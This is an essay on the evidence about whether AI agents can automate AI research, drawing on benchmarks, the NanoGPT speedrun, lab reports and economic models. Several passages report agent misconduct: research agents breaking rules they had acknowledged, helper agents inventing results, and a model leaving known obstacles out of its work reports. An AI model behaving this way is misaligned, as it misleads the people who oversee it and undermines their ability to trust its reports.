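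CORE-Bench, which is unrelated to the CORE score on nanochat's leaderboard, tests whether an agent can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to nearly 100% fifteen months later. Much of the work is installing old software and fixing whatever breaks, and error messages help with both.

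A test based on unpublished findings gives better evidence, because the agent can't have memorised them or find them online. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. They gave each question to Claude Opus 4.8, running in an open-source harness called OpenClaw, and asked it to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented GPUs and the open web.

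The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, managed the rented machines and typeset the finished papers. When four machines kept crashing and restarting, one agent traced the fault to a missing system directory. People stepped in to supply passwords, extend the deadline, ask for clearer writing and repair a bug in the harness. Before the runs, the researchers asked their collaborators to predict what would happen, and nine of the eleven who answered this question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

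### Fitting the code into a project

None of this shows that the agents can work within code that someone else designed. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment built their own repositories, which Kirgis and colleagues describe as sprawls of folders without clear, reusable parts. They add that academic research code often looks like this. One agent also saved an access token, a kind of password, in its repository.

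Anthropic makes a stronger claim about its own codebase. It defines good code partly as code that another engineer can understand and build on, and says many of its staff think Claude's code was worse than theirs in late 2025 and about as good by June 2026. It expects Claude's code to be better than theirs within the year. This is staff opinion, and Anthropic acknowledges that not everyone at the company agrees. The claimed improvement fits poorly with SlopCodeBench, where Claude Opus 4.7 wrote slightly more verbose code than Opus 4.5, though that benchmark didn't include Anthropic's newest model.

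Another reason not to apply the claim to nanochat is that Claude now writes most of the new code at Anthropic. The surrounding code is therefore increasingly in Claude's style, so new code in that style will fit. nanochat tested whether an agent would set aside its own habits and follow someone else's.

### Lowering a fixed score

The NanoGPT speedrun, the race behind modded-nanoGPT, is useful for comparing agents with people because it has a long public history. Contestants compete to train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 on eight GPUs in the least time. From May 2024 to March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records that cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

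A researcher went through all 77 with the help of Claude Code and rated how deep each idea was, on a scale with four levels:

| Depth | Meaning | Example from the speedrun |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | New research that others adopted widely | The Muon optimizer |
| Deep | A novel idea, or an unexpected use of one from another field | Extra inputs looked up by pairs of neighbouring tokens |
| Moderate | An adaptation that takes expertise | Raising the batch size in three phases |
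| Shallow | A library upgrade or a changed setting | Moving to PyTorch 2.5.0 |

Shallow and moderate ideas together made training about 21 times faster. Deep ideas and breakthroughs multiplied that by only about 1.5, for a total speedup of about 31-fold. The researcher also sorted the records by where their ideas came from. Imported techniques made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ones 3.0 times and ideas invented for the speedrun 1.6 times, which multiply to roughly the same total. Somebody who could only find and apply other people's ideas could therefore have done very well. These figures understate Muon's importance, though, because its main value lies outside the speedrun. Companies have since used it to train much larger models, such as Kimi K2, while a trick that saves seconds on this one small model may be useless elsewhere.

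The official history credits four of the records to AI systems, each alongside a person:

| Record | System | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | Hiverge, from Hiverge AI | Communication between GPUs, and the gates on connections that skip layers |
| 60 | Locus, from Intology | Two steps of the loss calculation combined into one GPU routine |
| 69 | Aster, from Aster Lab | How a GPU routine reads memory |
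| 72 | Station, from Dualverse AI | A higher minimum learning rate, and short sequences early in training |

All four ideas were shallow or moderate, and all were imported or adapted. That looks like the default to "hyperparameter tuning" that Karpathy admitted in autoresearch, but four records can't establish it. If one in five recent human records were deep (an invented figure), four picked at random would include no deep one 41% of the time. The history also doesn't show how many attempts failed, how much computing the systems used, or how closely people directed them. The teams built these systems specifically for machine-learning research, so the results may not carry over to Claude Code or Codex.

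In a less routine contribution, Station found that compiled code in the project had been silently ignoring a setting called `window_size`, a bug that people had missed for months. Bugs like this can mislead researchers. Someone could have tried several values, seen no difference in the loss beyond noise, and concluded that the setting didn't matter. The agents working on nanochat, by contrast, had suspected a bug in code that worked as its author intended.

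The four records are also old for this field. Kirgis and colleagues list a later speedrun experiment, from May 2026, in which Prime Intellect reported that its agents beat its human baseline.

Anthropic runs a similar private test on every new Claude model. It gives Claude code that trains a small model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

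These figures are self-reported, and the essay doesn't describe the starting code. The possible speedup depends heavily on how slow that code was. nanochat, for example, was already well tuned by March 2026, and the two rounds of autoresearch made it only 1.2 times faster. The essay also gives no human result for a longer effort, so it doesn't show how close an expert could get to a 52-fold speedup in a month. But every model faced the same task, so the rise from 3-fold to 52-fold is good evidence that Claude improved a great deal at this kind of work in eleven months.

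### Choosing experiments and judging results

The two unpublished papers had no such score. One, written partly at the UK AI Security Institute, was about whether a language model's personality can be split into separate traits and controlled by changing its weights. The other was about building an alarm that warns when a model for tables of data has become less accurate on new data, before anyone knows the right answers for that data. The original authors graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission, from 1 to 6. The agents got a 2 (reject) on the personality paper and a 1 (strong reject) on the alarm paper.

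The agents started well. Both reviewers noted that the first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches, which is better than the senseless variations Karpathy saw from his eight agents in February. The problems began when early results were disappointing. The personality agent had planned to spend 42 hours exploring but settled on a method after five. The alarm agent tried six approaches, dropped them all within fourteen hours, and then wrote a paper arguing that looking inside the model gives no advantage in detecting such failures. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts.

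The experiments behind these decisions were mostly too small and used hand-picked or artificial data. Suppose a new method really is better on 60% of datasets. In a test on ten datasets, it will win on five or fewer 37% of the time. In a test on 200, it will win on 100 or fewer about 0.3% of the time. An agent that drops an idea after one small test will therefore discard many good ones. Because these agents tried their most ambitious ideas first, those were the first ideas they lost this way.

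The agents could also send drafts to a reviewing model that saw only the paper, and to outside AI reviewing tools. Over fifteen rounds, the reviewing model never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that human reviewers raised later. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues think such reviews might be accurate enough to train better research agents, but they point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well.

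Some of the failures are familiar from nanochat. The agents acknowledged rules about how long to explore and how long the paper could be, then broke them, much as Opus 4.6 had done with Karpathy's style rules. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, over the conference's nine-page limit, and would have been rejected without review. Both agents also left more than half of their model budget unspent. One declared the project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection from its own reviewer. GPT-5.5 also stopped early on PostTrainBench, a test in which agents improve small models. According to a note beside its results, someone had to tell it to continue each time.

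The agents were better at catching false results than Karpathy's experience would suggest. In February, Opus had misread its own table of results. In these runs, helper agents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five. When a repeat experiment seemed to overturn the alarm paper's conclusion, the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake in them. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or distorted results to make a better story. The agents had much more trouble judging how much a result mattered than checking whether it was correct.

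To check whether the harness was to blame, the researchers gave the alarm question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. It found a real dataset that had shifted over time or place, which was an improvement, but its experiments were again too small, and it also reported a negative result. It had the opposite problem with money, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little to test the best one at scale.

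Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions, so they may have favoured their own approach. Several members of the core team disclose that they were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research. Still, the grades were so low that a milder reviewer would probably have rejected both papers too. The team also released the reviews and most of its materials for others to check.

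A few results point the other way. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Each method was scored by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. If the supervisor alone reaches 60% and the strong model reaches 80%, a method that reaches 70% has closed half the gap. Anthropic says two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents proposed their own hypotheses and designed every experiment.

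That is real experimental design, well beyond tuning settings. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, so the agents could always measure how far they had to go. The alarm agent had no such score to show that its six failed attempts were not enough. The method also didn't transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-size models, which is the usual risk when the score comes from a smaller version of the problem.

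The other exception concerns judgement more directly. Anthropic picked 129 moments from real sessions in which its researchers were investigating a problem with Claude, choosing points where the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. Models were given the session up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session ended, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It preferred the model's step 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and 64% for Mythos Preview (April 2026).

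A model could score 64% here even if its judgement were worse than the researchers'. Suppose that a person and a model each choose a good next step 70% of the time, independently of each other. If the model is tested only on moments when the person chose badly, it will still choose well in 70% of them, so it will appear better than an equally good person. Anthropic itself says that the comparison isn't like for like. The increase between the two models is more informative because both faced the same moments, but with 129 cases and a Claude model as judge, it could partly reflect noise or bias towards Claude's kind of answer.

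### Work inside the laboratories

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes what happens when researchers give their daily work to agents. OpenAI published it on 6 September and announced at the same time that, by its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

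OpenAI sorted the agents' output by type of work, using a list from the research group Epoch AI that covers deciding what to work on, designing, building, running experiments, analysing them and communicating the results. Output in every category grew between January and August. In January most of it was code, and by August the agents were also doing much more technical help and monitoring of training runs. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one has stopped holding them to work on other improvements. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the agents' output.

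That last figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI counted tokens and a decision takes few of them. An agent might use one sentence to choose between two experiments and then write 2,000 lines of code to run its choice. But OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, which is consistent with the small share.

In the report, a classifying agent read researchers' sessions, judged whether each task succeeded, and estimated how long it would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose from January to July. However, over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The success rate for tasks of that length is therefore more than twice the rate at which agents succeeded without help.

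Every intervention counts equally in the figure, whether it was a rescue or a brief clarification, and some may reflect a researcher changing their mind. Researchers also chose which tasks to delegate, presumably ones they thought an agent could do, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. These choices push the figure in different directions, and OpenAI published no sessions that would let outsiders judge the net effect.

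In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest post on the blog Noahpinion, the technology writer Ramez Naam draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same chart. He points out that even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the agents succeeded unaided only 86% of the time. He estimates that they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and that they did no better in July than over the seven months as a whole. The times on METR's benchmark are much longer. Claude Mythos Preview could do 80% of the tasks that take people three hours, and Naam extrapolates to about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is 16 times his estimate from OpenAI's chart.

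Naam acknowledges that benchmark tasks and researchers' requests aren't directly comparable, and the difference probably makes agents look weaker than they are. A benchmark task comes with a full description and an automatic check, while a researcher's request may be a single vague sentence. An agent that would eventually have succeeded alone also counts as needing help if the researcher corrects it first. The estimate is coarse too, since it depends on where the 80% line falls between groups of tasks of different lengths. His finding of no improvement is consistent with OpenAI's rising success rates, since more tasks could have succeeded with help while the share that succeeded without it stayed the same.

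Even so, the gap is in the direction nanochat would suggest. Benchmarks such as METR's mostly measure whether an agent can finish a task someone else has fully specified. On nanochat, the agents failed on things nobody had specified, and OpenAI's researchers presumably leave just as much unspecified.

Anthropic reports more favourable results, with Claude succeeding in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended problems in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counted as a success only if Claude clearly did the job without needing corrections. In one of these sessions, a routine software upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the machines, and Claude tested one setting after another until it found the debugging flag responsible. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally have taken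 a person two or three days.

The two companies' numbers are hard to reconcile. Both companies used their own models to grade their models' work, but OpenAI grouped tasks by length and Anthropic by how open-ended they were, and an open-ended task can be quick to complete. Anthropic's example suggests another explanation. Nobody had told Claude how to find the fault, but the goal was clear, since the jobs would either crash or not. An open-ended problem with a clear goal is much closer to autoresearch than to the tasks in the two NeurIPS papers.

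Both sets of figures are already dated. In early November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and classed it as the company's first public model to reach the High level for AI self-improvement in its safety framework. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes another finding from the same report, that GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller counterpart were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A supervisor relying on such reports would find results harder to judge, even if the work itself had improved.

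The closest thing to an outside check came out that same week. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data and staff interviews collected over 11 weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that people remain in control of research at Anthropic and use AI mostly as a research assistant, but saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have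 to take much of the assessment on trust. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details would have shown other companies how to go faster.

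## Does weakness on new code slow AI research?

In October 2025 Karpathy told Patel that agents had been little help on nanochat. Patel responded that most forecasts of a sudden acceleration in AI progress depend on AI automating AI research. People see an agent build an ordinary web application, he said, and imagine a thousand or a million copies of it inside OpenAI or DeepMind, "finding little architectural tweaks". If agents were unusually bad at this kind of work, the acceleration would come later or be smaller. Karpathy replied that Patel was getting at why his own timelines were "a bit longer".

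Anthropic now runs agents on roughly the scale that Patel imagined. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*.

### The argument in steps

Neither man set the argument out formally, but it comes to this:

1. AI progress will speed up dramatically only if AI automates AI research.
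2. AI research consists largely of writing code that nobody has written before.
3. Agents are worst at that kind of code.
4. So AI progress will be slower than the fastest forecasts say.

The conclusion also depends on the weakness lasting, an assumption neither of them stated. A weakness that disappears in 2026 would make little difference to a forecast for 2030.

Karpathy's forecast was slow only relative to more optimistic ones. He thought that agents able to do an employee's or an intern's work were about a decade away. In a later post, which thezvi (Zvi Mowshowitz) quotes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, he called his timelines 5 to 10 times more pessimistic than those at a San Francisco AI house party. New code was only one of his reasons, so refuting that argument would still leave the others to answer. He told Patel that agents couldn't remember what people told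 them or use a computer properly, and that the figure of a decade came partly from intuition, after some 15 years of watching predictions in the field.

### What a bottleneck allows

Suppose that agents speed up some of the work and leave the rest alone. If they do a share *p* of it *s* times as fast, the whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

For example, a research project might take 100 days, with 60 spent on familiar kinds of work and 40 on new code. If agents do the familiar work 10 times as fast, it takes 6 days. The new code still takes 40, so the project takes 46 days and goes about 2.2 times as fast. The numbers in the table are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real shares.

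| Share done 10 times as fast | Days left out of 100 | Overall speedup | Speedup if that share took no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 46 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 28 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 19 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 10.9 | 9.2 | 100 |

Programmers call this Amdahl's law. In the first row, even infinitely fast agents would only raise the speedup from 2.2 to 2.5. Shrinking the part agents can't do helps far more. Anthropic says human review has already become a bottleneck because its engineers now produce so much code.

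Even the 2.2-times speedup in the first row is large, though, since it would fit ten years of research into about four and a half. So weakness on new code can limit the acceleration, but the limit may still be high.

The formula also assumes people keep doing the same mix of work, but they don't. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, which means nobody would have done it. Such extra work is useful, but it doesn't necessarily speed up development of the next model.

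### How much of research is new code

Even when an idea is new, most of the code around it is ordinary. Muon's new step took one line in the simplified version shown earlier, and an experiment to test it would also need code to load data, save results and draw graphs. Anthropic argues that most progress doesn't need new ideas at all. It says paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart, and in between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. The history of the NanoGPT speedrun fits this view, since shallow and moderate ideas produced most of the gain.

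Counting lines of code can mislead, because the formula uses shares of time and one new line can take a week. The Decoder reports that contributors to the speedrun told METR that most of their time went into ideas that didn't work. Agents could save much of that time by coding those ideas faster, but choosing which idea to try next isn't a coding task.

A more serious problem is that the agents made mistakes on nanochat's code even though it was only uncommon, and not new in this sense either. If that happens throughout an unusual codebase, even a routine change to a laboratory's training code could go wrong, and a low share of new ideas would not be very reassuring. It therefore matters whether agents can become familiar with a laboratory's code.

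### Training on the laboratory's own code

An AI lab owns both its codebase and its model, so it can train the model on the codebase to make the code familiar. Karpathy couldn't train Claude or Codex on his code in October 2025.

Simply adding the private code to the pretraining text would probably do very little. nanochat's 8,304 lines come to about 83,000 tokens, so a codebase of ten million lines would be about 100 million. Patel put Llama 3's training text at 15 trillion tokens, so the private code would be about one part in 150,000, and the model would still tend to produce the common patterns. The laboratory would have to give the code more weight, for instance by training on it separately at the end, or by turning past changes into scored exercises for reinforcement learning. Meta already builds test tasks from its developers' sessions, and similar tasks could be used for training.

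The evidence on whether training a model on a codebase helps is indirect. In the puzzle experiment of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, enough extra practice made up for an action being rare. But with Cangjie, the new programming language, an agent that read the documentation and ran code did much better than models trained on Cangjie. So teaching a model to look things up may be more useful than teaching it the codebase.

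Training on old code could teach a model that the project averages gradients inside the optimizer, and perhaps why, but not whether next month's optimizer will work. The codebase also changes every day, and Anthropic's changes faster now that agents write most of it. So I expect training on private code would weaken the claim that agents are worst at unusual code, but leave the hardest part of research about as hard as before. Outsiders can't tell whether the laboratories already train on their own code.

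### Searching without understanding

The October argument also assumes that an agent has to write good new code on purpose. Autoresearch got around this requirement by trying about 700 changes and keeping about 20. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that five months after the interview, Karpathy wrote that "all LLM frontier labs will do this" and called it the "final boss battle". He said that doing it at a laboratory's scale was "just engineering" and would work. He planned for a swarm of agents to tune small models together and promote the most promising ideas to larger and larger ones, with people contributing "on the edges" if they wanted to.

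Promoting only the best ideas to larger tests would reduce the compute needed. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 ideas at 1 GPU-hour each, the best 50 at 20 GPU-hours each and the best 5 at 200 GPU-hours each. Each stage uses 1,000 GPU-hours, for a total of 3,000. Testing all 1,000 ideas at the largest size would use 200,000.

The saving is worthwhile only if small models predict which ideas help large ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that they do so imperfectly. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better pretraining algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at the frontier. Some improvements apparently help only large models, and a search that starts with small ones would discard those improvements in its first round.

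A search may also run out of things to improve. If two necessary parts of training each use 1 unit of compute and agents cut one of them to a tenth, the total falls from 2 units to 1.1. Cutting that part to a hundredth brings the total only to 1.01. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, meaning that progress speeds up and then stalls until agents can also improve the other part. Some parts also have a hard limit. A GPU routine that already runs at 50% of its maximum speed can get at most twice as fast. They expect agents to help most where checking a result takes little compute, such as making a finished model run faster, and least where it takes a lot, such as designing new architectures.

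Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent working on an algorithm to a robot helping to pick apples, and they name Karpathy among those who say AI only picks the low-hanging fruit. METR's speedrun test fits that claim, since six models that started from a highly tuned program made only small contributions. But the limit on what agents can find isn't fixed. In March 2026, agents working on nanochat found gains in code that Karpathy had already tuned by hand, which he said earlier models couldn't do.

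Such a search also falls short of self-improvement. As Kahn points out, the agent in autoresearch was tuning a different, much smaller model, so its successes didn't make the agent better. To improve its agents this way, a laboratory would have to transfer the gains to the model that runs them.

### Mowshowitz's reply, and what happened next

Like Karpathy, Mowshowitz had seen models keep trying to make the same wrong change because it matched their priors. He thought it was reasonable for a model to expect that almost nobody writes their own version of DDP, but he faulted the models for sticking to that expectation after being told about an exception.

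He therefore counted Karpathy's experience as evidence for longer timelines, but added that Karpathy's standard for acceptable code was probably very high and his problems "unusually hostile". He thought AI could make researchers much more productive by answering questions and helping with debugging, but he didn't expect that alone to set off a runaway process. He thought that would require agents to write large blocks of working code themselves.

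He disagreed much more strongly with Karpathy's prediction, in the same interview, that AI would change about as much in the next ten years as in the last ten. Karpathy expected this because, in his experience, everything has to improve together. When he rebuilt a 1989 neural network with 33 years of better algorithms, its error halved, but reducing it further took ten times as much data and much longer training. In reply, thezvi argued that a laboratory can often make up for one weak input by spending more on the others, and that AI was already speeding up its own development.

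Events have supported Mowshowitz's view of how soon agents would improve. Karpathy reported a sharp improvement in December 2025, about two months after the interview, and by March he was letting agents edit nanochat unsupervised. The claim that agents are worst at new code was a fair description of agents in autumn 2025, but it was out of date within one model generation.

### Anthropic's figures

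Anthropic has published more numbers on this question than most companies, and they bear on different steps of the argument.

| What Anthropic reported | Date | Step it bears on | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into its codebase | May 2026 | Agents are worst at new or unusual code | Against |
| The typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 | Progress will be slower than the fast forecasts | Weakly against |
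| Claude led 26% of AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February | August 2026 | The weakness will last | Against |
| Where a researcher had chosen well, models proposed a better next step about 20% of the time | June 2026 | Research depends on something agents do badly | For, with judgement in place of code |
| No sustained doubling in its pace of progress | September 2026 | Progress will be slower than the fast forecasts | For |

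The share of merged code was in the low single digits before February 2025, and its rise since then is good evidence that agents can work in a codebase they couldn't have found on the public internet. It is weak evidence about speed, because it counts lines. Suppose that writing code took 40% of a researcher's time and that Claude did 80% of this 10 times as fast. Only 32% of the work would speed up, so the researcher would work about 1.4 times as fast overall. Anthropic itself says the eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

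The 26% comes from an index that Anthropic built using Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At the level below, it "collaborates" by doing large portions under close direction. More than 90% of the work was at one of these two levels, and none was fully autonomous. Anthropic derived these shares from internal records such as Slack messages, so they may not match the shares of time spent.

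If they did, the index would fit with a pace that hasn't doubled. Suppose the 26% of work that Claude leads goes 10 times as fast, another 64% goes 1.5 times as fast, and the last 10% stays as it was. The work as a whole would then go about 1.8 times as fast. These speeds are invented, but they show how AI can take part in nearly all of the work without doubling its pace.

In Anthropic's next-step experiment, Mythos Preview's 64% came only from moments when the researcher had chosen badly. The 20% figure comes from a check on 127 other moments when the researcher's move was already strong, where the models did far worse. The agents behind the two rejected NeurIPS papers showed a similar weakness.

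So Karpathy's argument would fit the evidence of 2026 better if it were about judgement instead of new code. But it would then allow a larger speedup, because Anthropic puts setting the direction at a single-digit percentage of the work. If 5% of the work stayed as slow as before and agents did the rest 10 times as fast, research would go 6.9 times as fast. Anthropic also suggests that models may eventually acquire research taste, as they have other skills they once lacked.

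### Whether faster research would feed on itself

The opening premise is that a dramatic speedup requires AI to automate AI research. Patel himself raised a related doubt, that AI might be like compilers and better programming languages, which made programmers more productive without causing an explosion. Karpathy agreed that it was hard to say where AI begins, and said he saw a continuum from code editors to agents.

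Cunningham and colleagues distinguish automating AI research from self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress would keep speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as staff and computing. Automating research doesn't guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, because each discovery may make the next one harder. Progress can also speed up without automated research, because better models bring in revenue that pays for the computing and data needed to build even better ones.

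Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities:

return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing needed to train a model to a given level of performance. By one estimate, algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The return to research is therefore about 1, which means that after a 1% gain in efficiency, a laboratory needs about 1% more effort to keep progressing at the same rate.

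They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. Judging by past models, a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. So for AI to supply the extra 1% of effort without help, each point must raise research effort by about 1/6.5, or 15%.

They then estimate how much each point has actually added. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported about four times as much output with Mythos Preview as without AI. A fourfold gain compounded over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%.

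Recent points could be worth more than the average, however. If the first eight points had raised output by a third and the last eight had tripled it, the total would still be fourfold, but each of the last eight would be worth almost 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point is probably increasing.

The estimate should also be lower because they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and because people's work is only one input to research. They cite another estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of training models, with computing making up most of the rest. If a fourfold gain applied only to that third, total effort would be about 1.6 times as large, a rise of 3% per point. This rough calculation follows their method and assumes that extra labour can partly replace computing. If experiments have to wait for chips, the gain would be even smaller.

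Their paper suggests also estimating the same quantity from the share of research spending that goes on running AI agents. Older data imply that one more point of capability is worth about as much as running 16% to 35% more agents. If those figures are right, the 15% threshold couldn't be reached until agents made up at least half of all research spending. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. It didn't publish the starting point, and a 100-fold rise from 0.1% would reach only 10%.

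Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports no sustained doubling, which is consistent with all this but doesn't rule out that a feedback loop has started. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the loop somewhat like an epidemic. A reproduction number above 1 means that each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. At 1.1, an effect would grow by only a third over three cycles, which would be hard to notice, but would reach 2.6 times its original size after ten. Conversely, money and chips can produce rapid progress without such a loop.

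In a July note for METR (2026), two of the economics paper's authors called its calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a substantial acceleration. The paper lists data that laboratories could publish to narrow the range. Some of the easiest to collect would be research managers' estimates of how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing, and with both.
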